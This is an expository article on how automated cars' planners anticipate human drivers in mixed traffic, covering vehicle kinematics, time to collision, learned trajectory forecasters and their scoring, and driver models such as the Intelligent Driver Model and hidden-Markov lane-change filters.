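# Predicting Human Drivers' Control Actions for Safe Planning in Mixed Traffic

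## What a driver's control actions are and why a planner needs to anticipate them

An automated car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a person at the controls. Such cars already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company's cars have driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Most of the vehicles around automated cars still have human drivers, and this combination is usually called mixed traffic.

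Cars could in principle send each other their plans by radio, but ordinary cars don't, so an automated car must infer what the people around it will do. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that the car has no direct access to those people's intentions or planned manoeuvres, and must act on partial observations and on uncertain inferences from motion, context and traffic rules. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's next movements, works from those inferences. It needs at least some idea of where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Researchers disagree about whether it also needs to know what the drivers intend and what they are about to do with the pedals and steering wheel.

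### From intention to position

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants the next exit but is in the wrong lane, so she decides to move over in front of a van. That decision is her intention. She carries it out with a lane change, which is a manoeuvre, or named stretch of driving with a beginning and an end. The lane change consists of many small movements of the accelerator, brake and steering wheel, which are her control inputs, or control actions. These movements make the car accelerate and follow a curved path. Acceleration adds up over time to a change of speed, and speed adds up to a change of position. Other road users mostly see the change of position.

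*A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (Di and Shi, 2020) sorts driving choices into three levels, which are strategic (the route), tactical (keeping or changing lane) and operational (the pedals and the turn signal). It also defines a driver model, in general form, as a rule or learned function that maps the traffic situation to the driver's acceleration and steering angle.

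A driver's intentions and control inputs do not match one to one, so an observer who knows one still has to guess the other. A driver who intends to yield can lift off the accelerator early or brake late and hard, and the other car gets its gap either way. Light braking before a junction may mean that the driver is going to turn, is letting someone through, or has seen a pothole.

### The bicycle model

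The kinematic bicycle model is the standard link between inputs and positions. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that the wheels roll without slipping sideways. "Kinematic" means that the model describes motion by geometry alone and leaves out forces. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present it with speed and steering angle as the inputs. A car's speed is itself the result of accelerating or braking, however, so the more useful version for traffic takes acceleration as the input and lets speed follow from it. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) uses this version to move simulated vehicles:

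$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

A dot over a symbol means its rate of change over time. The point (x, y) is the middle of the rear axle, θ is the direction the car points, measured from the x axis, and v is its forward speed. L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. The two inputs are φ, the angle of the front wheels relative to the car's body, and a, the acceleration, which is negative when the driver brakes.

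The first two equations mean that the car moves in the direction it is pointing. The third gives the rate at which it turns. Dividing that rate by the speed gives the curvature of the path, κ = tan φ / L, which is the amount of turning per metre travelled and the inverse of the turning radius. Speed cancels, so in this model the shape of the path depends only on the steering angle and the wheelbase.

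Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, measured a 2011 Nissan Leaf and found a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 17.3, so the steering wheel turns 17.3 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. If the driver turns the steering wheel by 27 degrees, the front wheels turn by about 1.5 degrees and the car follows a circle with a radius of about 100 m, which is a curvature of about 0.01 per metre. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car is about 0.3 m from its original path after half a second and about 4.5 m from it after two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane.

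Aertssen and colleagues also tested the model's accuracy. Every tenth of a second, they started it from the Leaf's measured state, fed it the car's actual steering and acceleration, and compared its path with the measured one over the next five seconds. In gentle cornering, with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the mean error was 0.17 m along the path and 0.38 m across it. At 6 m/s² the errors grew to 2.5 m and 2.9 m, because the tyres slip and a real car runs wide of the model's circle. A model that included tyre slip brought both errors below half a metre. In ordinary driving, the geometric model is accurate enough that not knowing the driver's next input is likely to be the larger source of error. In a hard swerve, the geometric model itself adds metres of error, and an observer seldom knows another car's tyres or load, which a tyre-slip model needs.

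The model also runs backwards. *Waymax* (2023), which describes Waymo's simulator for driving research, takes acceleration and curvature as a vehicle's actions and recovers them from recorded traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formulas:

$$a = \frac{v' - v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta' - \theta}{d}$$

Here v and θ are the speed and heading at one recorded moment, v′ and θ′ are those at the next, Δt is the time between the two moments, and d is the distance the vehicle covered. The formulas describe only the vehicle's motion, so they do not distinguish light braking from lifting off the accelerator if the car slows by the same amount.

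### A car ahead brakes

Suppose an automated car follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, or one second of travel. The driver ahead brakes hard, at 6 m/s². After *t* seconds of constant braking at a rate *a*, the speed of the car ahead is lower by *at* than it would have been without braking, and its position is ½*at*² further back.

| Time since braking began | Difference in acceleration | Difference in speed | Difference in position |
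|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 0.6 m/s | 0.03 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s | 0.75 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s | 3 m |
| 2 s | 6 m/s² | 12 m/s | 12 m |

A tenth of a second after a driver starts to brake, the braking is already at full strength, but the car is only three centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Braking takes time to change the car's speed, and the change in speed takes time to change its position. The difference in position grows with the square of the time, so it is small when a planner has the most time to respond.

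When a human driver brakes with an automated car 15 m behind, and both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the automated car has little time to respond. If it brakes equally hard, both cars need the same distance to stop, so the gap shrinks by the distance the automated car covers before it responds. That is 1.5 m for every tenth of a second, so a one-second delay uses up the whole gap.

A planner gains no head start, however, if it computes the other car's acceleration from measured positions, because the acceleration then comes from the same slowly changing numbers. Measurement error makes this worse. With independent errors of 5 cm and ten readings a second, subtracting successive positions twice gives an acceleration that is typically wrong by about 12 m/s², twice the braking itself. Smoothing the readings over a longer period reduces the error but takes time. The driver's input is an earlier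 sign than the car's position only if the planner has other evidence of it, such as a brake light, or predicted the braking before it began, for instance because the car ahead was closing on a queue. Driver models make predictions of this kind.

### How an automated car perceives, predicts and plans

Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes the classic sequence of perception, prediction and planning in the robotaxi of Zoox, an Amazon company. The perception software uses cameras, radar, infrared cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, track their movement and place them on a detailed map. The prediction software then uses a picture of the scene from above, with about 60 layers of information, to produce a set of possible paths with probabilities for every moving thing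 in it. It predicts up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates the paths every tenth of a second. The planner uses these paths to decide how the robotaxi should move.

Predictions include probabilities because the same past motion can lead to several futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. The car's motion so far fits both, so the planner has to rule out any path for its own vehicle that would lead to a collision in either case.

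A planner replans continually. In model predictive control, a widely used scheme, it computes the best sequence of accelerations and steering angles for the next few seconds, carries out only the first step, and then solves the problem again from the newly measured state. Different parts of the system also run at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that processes 30 camera images a second, updates its map twice a second, replans about ten times a second and corrects its flight about 200 times a second. A planner therefore works with the latest output of each part, some of which is slightly old.

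Replanning removes much of the harm of a bad forecast. In the braking example, a forecast that assumes the other car will hold its current speed, made just as the braking starts, puts the car 12 m too far ahead at the two-second mark. Repeating the forecast with the car's lower speed reduces that error to 6.75 m after half a second and 3 m after a full second. Replanning cannot recover the time lost before the update, however, and a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m in half a second.

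In newer systems the stages are less separate. Waymo describes one large model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while another, a vision-language model trained on images and text, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third component that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the robotaxi. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues observe that "end-to-end" designs, which learn to go from sensor data to driving in one piece, blur the boundaries between perceiving, deciding and acting, but the car must still be able to do all three. The system must therefore still contain some expectation about other drivers, even if it isn't in an identifiable part of the code.

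### What a planner can observe without messages

Without radio messages, a planner can use other vehicles' motion, brake lights, turn signals, and position in the lane, as well as right-of-way rules.

Drivers signal their intentions through how they move, such as by slowing down to let somebody merge or edging towards a lane line to show where they want to go. *DeepSignals* (2019), a paper on reading vehicle lights from video, describes these motion cues as subtle, dependent on context and near-term, meaning that they appear only shortly before the manoeuvre. Amazon Science mentions an earlier cue, the newly turned front wheels of a parked car, which show the steering angle φ almost directly before the car has moved.

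A brake light is the nearest thing to a direct view of the pedal. On most cars it shows that the driver is braking but not how hard, so in the example above it wouldn't show whether the deceleration is 1 m/s² or 6 m/s². Brake lights are also hard to read with a camera. *TLD* (2024), which introduces a dataset of labelled tail-light images, lists varied lighting, the many shapes of lamp, different patterns by day and night, and low resolution among the difficulties. Turn signals add other difficulties because they flash, another vehicle may hide one side of the car, and a left signal appears on the left of a car ahead but on the right of an oncoming one.

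Turn signals are the most direct sign of what a driver intends, but drivers often omit them or give them late. In *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024) studied 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden, using the cars' own records of when the signal was on. They counted a lane change as started once the car moved sideways at 0.15 m/s or came within 5 cm of the lane line. The signal was on before the start in 59.9% of cases, came on only afterwards in 32.9%, and was never used in 7.2%. So in about 40% of lane changes, the signal would have given a planner no warning before the manoeuvre started. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because eleven professional drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes. Earlier studies cited in the paper report widely different rates. Twelve drivers on a highway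 from Beijing to Baoding in China signalled in about 40% of lane changes, while drivers in Ohio, with an observer in the passenger seat, signalled in 92%. When the researchers told the Chinese drivers to signal before each lane change on the drive back to Beijing, the share rose only to about 65%.

Turn signals are the weakest cue in emergencies, when a planner would most want them. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, published an analysis of 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes from a year-long recording of 241 people in their own cars. For planned moves to the left, 85% of drivers signalled, compared with 24% for unplanned moves made to avoid hitting something ahead. The sample is small and includes only crashes and near-crashes, but the difference makes sense because a driver swerving to avoid a crash has more urgent things to do than signal.

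Right-of-way rules narrow down what a driver might do, since a driver facing a stop sign should stop. But some drivers break the rules, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues list speeding, crossing solid lines, turning from the wrong lane and running red lights among the violations that a prediction has to allow for. The rules also don't cover everything. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that in a congested lane change, the law forbids a collision but leaves drivers to work out how a gap should open. They settle this by custom, mostly through the way they move their cars.

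### Safety-critical interactions and time to collision

Most of the time, drivers share a road without interacting. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition from Markkula and colleagues (2020), under which road users interact when the behaviour of at least two of them appears to be influenced by the possibility that both want the same piece of road at the same time. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact in this sense, because the lights determine who goes. An interaction is safety-critical when a collision will follow within seconds unless somebody brakes, accelerates or steers. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) use the related term criticality for the combined risk to everybody involved if the situation continues.

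The best-known measure of it is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time left until two road users collide if both keep their present path and speed, as *HERMES* (2026) explains. For one car behind another in the same lane, *hia-gat* (2026) computes it as

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}$$

and only while the follower is closing in. Otherwise no collision lies ahead and the measure has no value.

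The braking example shows the problem with assuming that both cars "keep their present speed". When the driver ahead first touches the brake, both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, so time to collision is undefined. Half a second later, the gap is 14.25 m and the closing speed is 3 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 4.75 seconds. But if the driver ahead keeps braking and the automated car does nothing, the cars will collide in about 1.7 seconds.

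Some versions of the measure therefore include the driver's input. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews measures that take relative acceleration into account, and *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) extends time to collision with the bicycle model, holding acceleration and steering angle constant where Hayward held speed constant. In the example, such a measure would give 2.2 seconds as soon as braking began, but it would give the same low figure for a driver who braked briefly and then released the pedal. Any time to collision depends on a guess about what the driver will do next, and the crudest guess is that speed, acceleration or steering angle will stay constant.

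The constant-speed version works best for one car following another. At intersections it is often infinite, as Westhofen and colleagues explain, because two cars' paths may cross without the calculation placing both cars at the same point at the same moment. For crossing traffic, researchers often add post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the point of conflict and the other arriving there. It is measured after the encounter and indicates how close the two came to colliding.

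### Four views of what to anticipate

One view is that position forecasts are enough, because trajectory forecasters trained on large amounts of recorded traffic can implicitly learn the intentions and pedal movements that matter. A second is that the planner should use driver models to predict intentions and control inputs explicitly, because these precede and explain the other car's motion. A third is that no forecast made in advance can be right, because the other driver responds to what the automated car does. A fourth is that the planner should stay safe against every input a driver may reasonably make, rather than pick the most likely future.

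They disagree about whether anyone can recover a driver's inputs from outside the car, how people use the pedals and steering wheel in a traffic conflict, whether an automated car changes that, and whether better predictions make driving safer. Robotaxi crashes and recalls are also relevant to the last question.

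## The view that forecasting positions is enough

A collision happens when two road users occupy the same place at the same time. A planner with accurate forecasts of other vehicles' positions can therefore keep its own car out of those places without any information about their drivers. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) tests forecasts on a planner of this kind. The planner treats each car as a 4.8 by 2 m rectangle and checks whether its own rectangle would overlap another during the next six seconds. It then adds penalties for passing within 4 m of another road user, for slow progress and for harsh driving. The calculation doesn't use other drivers' intentions or their pedal and steering inputs.

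Sensors can also measure positions from outside, so researchers can check a forecast without interviewing the driver or instrumenting her car. Recordings of ordinary traffic need no separate labeling, because researchers can give a network the first few seconds and compare its forecast with what happened next. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) drew 541 million training examples from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's cars with people at the wheel. Each example has five seconds of past motion and eleven seconds of future motion. They trained 84 networks of different sizes and found that prediction error fell predictably as they used more computing power. As the error fell, the simulated cars also drove better.

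Replanning also makes the view more plausible, because it limits the harm from a bad forecast. The simulated planner in that work made a new plan every tenth of a second. The near future is also easier to predict. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minds on the Move*, call forecasts of up to two seconds "relatively straightforward", because drivers need time to react and a vehicle's motion therefore changes little. This holds for most traffic, but a driver who brakes hard changes the vehicle's motion substantially within that time.

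### Inside a trajectory forecaster

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design that most current forecasters share before modifying it. One version of the resulting forecaster won Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge.

The forecaster starts from a map and a list of road users. The list gives each road user's size, type (car, cyclist or pedestrian) and recent positions, speeds and headings. The map consists of short line segments that mark lanes and crosswalks. Many forecasters first describe each road user and piece of map relative to its own position and heading, so that a left turn looks the same whichever way the road points. Small neural networks then turn each motion history and piece of map into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. Older forecasters instead drew the road users and map as a picture seen from above, which took more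 computing and blurred fine detail.

Next, the forecaster has to relate the road users to each other and to the road. It does this with attention, a learned weighted average:

$$z_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{D})}$$

Here z′ᵢ is the new vector for road user *i*, and vⱼ carries the information about item *j*, which may be another vehicle or a stretch of lane. The network computes qᵢ from road user *i* and kⱼ from item *j*, each as a list of D numbers. The better qᵢ and kⱼ match, the larger the weight wᵢⱼ. The vector for a car on a slip road can therefore include information about the speed of the van it would have to merge in front of. In Zhou and colleagues' forecaster, each vehicle's vector attends in turn to its own past, the map and the other vehicles, and the network goes through this cycle twice.

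The decoder, the last part, produces several candidate futures. It starts from a fixed number K of learned vectors, usually six for the final output. Each vector attends to the encoded scene and becomes one path with a confidence score. Zhou and colleagues let each candidate also attend to the earlier ones, so that later candidates cover different futures. MTR and Wayformer, two influential forecasters from 2022, produced 64 candidates and then pruned or merged them to about six.

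Baniodeh and colleagues predict futures one step at a time, as a language model generates text. At each step the network samples a small movement for each of eight road users, based on all their movements so far. Running it many times gives many futures, which a clustering step reduces to a few. Other networks output control inputs and compute the positions from them.

Training is difficult because each recording contains only one future. If a car is equally likely to turn left or go straight, a network trained to predict a single path with squared error would predict one between the two roads, which no driver takes. Most forecasters therefore use winner-takes-all training, in which the network proposes K paths and training adjusts only the one closest to what happened and raises its probability. This leaves the other paths available to represent other futures.

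*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that winner-takes-all training keeps the candidates varied but distorts their probabilities. The training behaves like K-means, a method that divides data into K groups around their averages, and it tends to split one common behaviour into several groups. Suppose that 80% of drivers go straight, at various speeds, and 20% turn left. If the network uses five candidates for going straight and one for turning, each straight path gets about 16% and the turn gets 20%, so the turn ranks first even though most drivers go straight. Wu and colleagues merged neighbouring candidates or shared probability among them, which improved the final forecasts without retraining.

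### Scoring the best of several guesses

The usual scores measure distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its end. With K candidates, benchmarks count only the best one:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_k^{(t)} - y^{(t)} \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k} \lVert \hat{y}_k^{(T)} - y^{(T)} \rVert$$

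ŷ is candidate *k*'s position at time step *t*, y is the actual position, and T is the last step. Argoverse 2 is a public collection of 250,000 traffic scenes from six cities. For each scene, a forecaster uses five seconds of motion to predict the next six. Recent forecasting papers such as *MoCAR* (2026) report scores on Argoverse 2 with K = 6.

Scoring only the best guess is sensible when a driver could have done several things, because it doesn't penalize a forecaster for also predicting a left turn that the driver decided against. But identifying the best guess requires knowing which path the driver took, and a planner doesn't know that in advance. A forecaster that gives the straight path a 90% probability and the left turn 10% gets the same minADE as one that reverses those probabilities. Adding four more candidates that run through buildings doesn't worsen the score either.

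Wang trained two small forecasters on 5,000 scenes, and which one was more accurate depended on how their guesses were scored. When the best of six guesses counted, the first had an average error of 0.94 m and the second 1.36 m. When only the guess ranked most probable counted, the first had an average error of 1.74 m and the second 1.53 m. The first forecaster's guesses were spread over several metres, while the second's were within about a metre of each other.

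Other scores favour different sets of guesses. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no guess ends near the actual endpoint, which on Argoverse 2 means within 2 m. Waymo's main score, soft mAP, also uses the confidences and gives no credit for a second guess in the same place. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, trained one network on Waymo's data and chose its six guesses in two ways. When the guesses were spread out to cover more possibilities, they scored 0.50 on soft mAP, where higher is better, with a final error of 1.33 m. Placing them to minimise distance reduced the final error to 1.03 m but lowered soft mAP to 0.16. Each set beat the comparable forecasters in the paper on its stronger score, although both sets came from the same trained network.

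Even when the six guesses were spread out, all of them missed in 9% of cases. Position forecasting is therefore good but far from solved, and a small gain on one of these scores may come only from how the guesses were placed. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) likewise finds that displacement errors are a poor guide to how much a forecaster helps a planner.

### Separate and joint forecasts

Suppose two drivers, A and B, meet where two lanes merge into one. Each yields half the time, and because they watch each other, they almost never both go or both wait. A separate (or "marginal") forecast treats each driver alone and correctly gives each a 50% chance of going. A planner that combines the two forecasts as if they were independent will calculate a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast predicts the whole scene at once and can correctly put both of these chances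 near zero.

| Outcome | Separate forecasts combined | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 25% | 49% |
| B goes, A yields | 25% | 49% |
| Both go | 25% | 1% |
| Both yield | 25% | 1% |

An automated car behind them would brake for a crash that has a 1% chance of happening. Yet both separate forecasts are right, so no score calculated one vehicle at a time can detect the problem. Researchers therefore also count how often predicted vehicles collide and use scene-level scores, which are based on the best of K whole scenes instead of the best guess for each vehicle. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) points out that picking the best of 20 guesses separately for each of N road users treats all 20ᴺ combinations as valid, which favours variety over realism.

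In joint forecasting, the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Six candidates for each of ten vehicles give about 60 million scenes. A forecaster can instead predict only K complete scenes, as Zhou and colleagues do, or restrict joint forecasts to pairs of vehicles that interact, as *RetroMotion* (2025) does. Requiring consistency can also reduce accuracy. The joint version of *Scene Transformer* (2021) predicted fewer overlapping vehicles than the separate version but did worse on per-vehicle scores, and the gap widened in scenes with more vehicles to predict.

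*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared several approaches on Argoverse 2, all starting from the same forecaster. Multiplying separate forecasts and keeping the six most probable scenes gave a final error of 2.46 m for the best scene. Training the same network on whole scenes raised the error slightly, to 2.52 m, and only a redesigned decoder lowered it, to 2.20 m. That version also had the lowest share of vehicles in predicted collisions, at 0.85% compared with 0.94% for the multiplied forecasts. Ignoring interaction therefore made the forecasts only modestly worse on average, probably because most vehicles in a scene aren't interacting.

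Wang tested whether the link between vehicles' forecast paths changes what a planner does. He started with joint forecasts, in which each scene pairs a path for the automated car with paths for the surrounding traffic. He then recombined every learned path for the car with every learned traffic scene, which is the step from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. This left each vehicle's own forecast and every per-vehicle score unchanged. The planner's choice changed in 3.0% of cases, or in 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to scenes that closely matched the path it was considering.

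The changed choices were not clearly worse when Wang compared them with the recorded traffic. But his forecasting models were small, the futures they learned differed little from each other, and recorded traffic can't react to a new choice. The result confirms that per-vehicle scores don't measure something planners use, but it doesn't show whether joint forecasts lead to safer driving. Joint forecasts may even be a disadvantage for some planners. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) alternates between working out its own best move and the other drivers' best replies. It did better with separate forecasts, because a joint forecast had already fixed what the other drivers would do.

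### Objections and replies

Forecasters sometimes predict unrealistic motions. Konstantinidis and colleagues show a scene in which one vehicle has to yield to another. Their best winner-takes-all forecaster predicted six versions of the scene, including one in which both vehicles suddenly drive backwards and one in which they stop abruptly. None included the left turn that one of the drivers actually made. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which never penalises a bad prediction as long as another is close to what happened. Wu and colleagues warn that a planner that gives weight to many improbable futures may brake hard in normal traffic.

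The reply is to train the forecaster differently. Konstantinidis and colleagues also built a generative forecaster, which turns each random draw of numbers into one complete scene. In training, every scene it produces has to match the recording. Its scenes looked plausible, with the second car always yielding first and then turning or going straight. The final error fell to 2.01 m, but the share of vehicles in predicted collisions rose to 1.5%.

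A more serious objection is that an ordinary forecast does not account for what the automated car is about to do. The forecaster predicts where the other vehicles will go, and the planner then fits the car's path around them. Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Planner for Autonomous Driving with Consistency Models*, observe that such a car only reacts, and may get stuck at a merge where a human driver would edge forward until someone let them in.

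Their network predicts and plans in one step. It takes the map, everyone's recent motion and the automated car's goal, and generates future trajectories for the car and up to four of its neighbours together. The car's trajectory is its plan. Because the network learned from human driving, its plans include edging forward and yielding. While generating a plan, the method also nudges it towards the goal and away from excessive acceleration or turning, which it calculates from the planned positions. The plans ended within 0.2 m of the recorded driver's endpoint, but this is weak evidence that the method works well, because the network was given that endpoint as its goal.

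Baniodeh and colleagues turn a forecasting model into a planner with less change. They train a network to forecast eight road users jointly, then briefly retrain it to output only the automated car's path along a given route. *CogDrive*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), keeps forecasting and planning separate, but its plan allows for several joint futures. The plan begins with one stretch that is safe in all of them, then branches. The shared stretch lasts longer than the replanning cycle, so the car gets a new plan before it has to commit to a branch.

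These methods let the car's plan and the forecast depend on each other, but they learn the dependence from recordings of actions that occurred together. Suppose that in many recordings one car goes and the other yields, and that in some of them the first driver went because the other had already slowed down. A planner that predicts the other driver will yield whenever its own car goes would then be too optimistic. Recordings alone don't easily reveal whether one driver yielded because the other went, or the other went because the first was yielding.

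The last objection is that a position forecast doesn't explain why a driver acts. Liao and colleagues argue that forecasting models learn statistical patterns and don't account for drivers' decisions, which matter most beyond two seconds. They added an estimate of how safe each driver feels and a profile of each driver's style, which improved long-range forecasts by 12% to 28% on three datasets. Supporters of position forecasting can fairly reply that the improved model still predicts positions and derives both additions from recorded motion. The information was already in the positions, and a network trained on far more data might learn it without these additions. Huang and colleagues likewise infer yielding or aggressive behaviour from pairs of paths, by adding up how far the bearing from one car to the other turns as they pass.

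More data may not be enough, however. Huang and colleagues note that conflicts between drivers are rare in recordings, so the statistical patterns are weakest in the situations where planning most depends on them. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their gains from more computing were levelling off. The remaining error may be truly unpredictable, but they suspect that the narrow set of inputs is partly responsible. Their network received each road user's position, heading, speed and size, but no brake lights or turn signals.

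## The view that intentions and control inputs should be predicted

A driver's intention explains her control inputs, and those inputs cause her car's motion. Supporters of this view therefore want a planner to predict what other drivers intend and how they will accelerate, brake and steer, and then to calculate their cars' positions from those predictions.

One advantage of predicting control inputs is that the forecast respects vehicle physics. A network that outputs positions directly can place a car slightly too far forward at one step and slightly too far back at the next. Errors of a few centimetres can imply accelerations that ordinary tyres can't produce, so a forecast with a very low displacement error may still describe a motion no car could make.

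A driver's control inputs also change before the car's position does. A driver model that predicts hard braking from its cause, such as a queue ahead, therefore gives the planner more time to respond than detecting the braking from the car's position would.

The last argument is that drivers' habits tend to carry over from one situation to another. A driver who keeps a long gap on one stretch of road will probably keep one on the next, and will probably brake if somebody cuts in. If a planner can infer the habit from a few seconds of ordinary driving, it can predict what the driver will do in a situation where it has never observed her.

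### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, shows how these arguments work in practice. Researchers use it widely in traffic simulation and as a baseline for newer methods. It gives the driver's acceleration as

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

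Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast she is closing on it. The other five symbols describe the driver. Her desired speed on an empty road is v₀, the gap she leaves when standing still is s₀, and her desired headway, the time she takes to cover the gap, is T seconds. Her maximum acceleration is a, and her comfortable braking rate is b. The formula combines these into s*, the gap she would like to have at this moment. She speeds up when the road is clear and she is below v₀, and slows down when the gap is too small compared with s*.

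Suppose a driver travels at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car at the same speed. Her desired speed is 30 m/s, her standstill gap is 2 m, and a and b are 1 and 2 m/s². If she wants a headway of 1.5 seconds, s* is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m, and her acceleration is 1 − (20/30)⁴ − (32/30)² ≈ −0.34 m/s², so she brakes gently. If she wants 0.8 seconds, s* is 18 m and she accelerates at 0.44 m/s² to get closer. The table adds three other situations for the same two headways.

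| Situation at 20 m/s | Wants 1.5 s | Wants 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m behind a car at the same speed | −0.34 m/s² | +0.44 m/s² |
| 20 m behind a car at the same speed | −1.76 m/s² | −0.01 m/s² |
| 150 m from a stationary queue | −0.53 m/s² | −0.33 m/s² |
| 100 m from a stationary queue | −2.21 m/s² | −1.74 m/s² |

The second row could describe the moment after another car has merged into the gap. The cautious driver brakes noticeably and the other carries on as before, so it helps the planner a great deal to know which driver it is dealing with. Near a stationary queue, the two drivers behave much alike because their closing speed matters more than their preferred headway. The planner can then predict braking without knowing much about the driver.

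### Inferring a driver's traits

A planner can't observe T, but it can compare what each kind of driver would do with what it sees. Suppose it starts by thinking the two drivers equally likely, and then measures an acceleration of −0.3 m/s² in the first situation. The measurement has a typical error of 0.3 m/s², with errors that follow the bell-shaped normal (or Gaussian) distribution. The reading is 0.035 m/s² from the cautious driver's predicted value and 0.742 m/s² from the other's. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it explains the reading:

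$$P(T = 1.5\text{ s}) = \frac{0.5\,e^{-\frac12(0.035/0.3)^2}}{0.5\,e^{-\frac12(0.035/0.3)^2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac12(0.742/0.3)^2}} \approx 0.955$$

One reading has raised the probability that the driver is cautious from 50% to over 95%. If the typical measurement error were 1 m/s², the same reading would raise it only to 57%, so the method depends on how precisely sensors can measure another car's acceleration.

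It also depends on the list of possible explanations. A driver who is content with 0.8 seconds might brake at 0.3 m/s² because she has seen brake lights two cars ahead, and the calculation would wrongly count that as evidence of caution. Measuring again a tenth of a second later wouldn't help much, since the brake lights would still be on. Practical filters track many values of T and of the other parameters at once, so they can represent more kinds of driver, but they are still limited to the causes their designers included.

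### Recognising manoeuvres

The same reasoning works for manoeuvres. In *Lane-change Intention Estimation for Car-following Control in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues estimate whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. They use NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements filmed on two California freeways. Their filter tracks eleven quantities that an automated car could measure from outside: the target car's forward speed, sideways speed and distance from the lane line, and its distance and speed relative to each of four neighbours.

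The filter consists of two hidden Markov models, one for changing lanes and one for staying in lane. A hidden Markov model represents a process as a series of stages that can't be observed directly, each of which makes some measurements more likely than others. As new measurements arrive, the filter calculates how probable the whole sequence of measurements is under each model and divides one probability by the other. If the ratio is above a threshold, the filter converts it into a probability of cutting in.

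The planner uses this probability to place an imaginary car ahead, which it then follows. If the real car ahead is 40 m away, the car in the next lane is 10 m ahead, and the probability of a cut-in is 50%, the imaginary car is 25 m ahead. The planner therefore starts to open a gap before the other car crosses the line, and widens it smoothly as the probability rises.

Lane changes are rare, which makes the threshold important. Zhang and colleagues' data contain 1,090 lane-change sequences and 101,238 lane-keeping ones, so a filter that always predicted lane keeping would be right 98.9% of the time but useless. Even if the measurements are 20 times more probable under a lane change than under lane keeping (a likelihood ratio of 20), the probability of a lane change is only about 18%, because there are 93 lane-keeping sequences for every lane change. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as equally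 likely beforehand, so their threshold has to account for how rare lane changes are.

Filters of this kind make mistakes even with much better information. In *Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic of Manned and Unmanned Vehicles*, Lu, Hossain and colleagues trained six hidden Markov models on pedal and steering wheel readings from a driving simulator, along with the car's speed and lane position. The filter used about one second of readings at a time and correctly recognised 86.7% of 4,197 sequences. It recognised 94% of acceleration sequences but only 78% of braking sequences. In their system, the human-driven car sends its data to the automated car by radio. Without such messages, an automated car would have to recognise braking from the other car's motion and brake lights.

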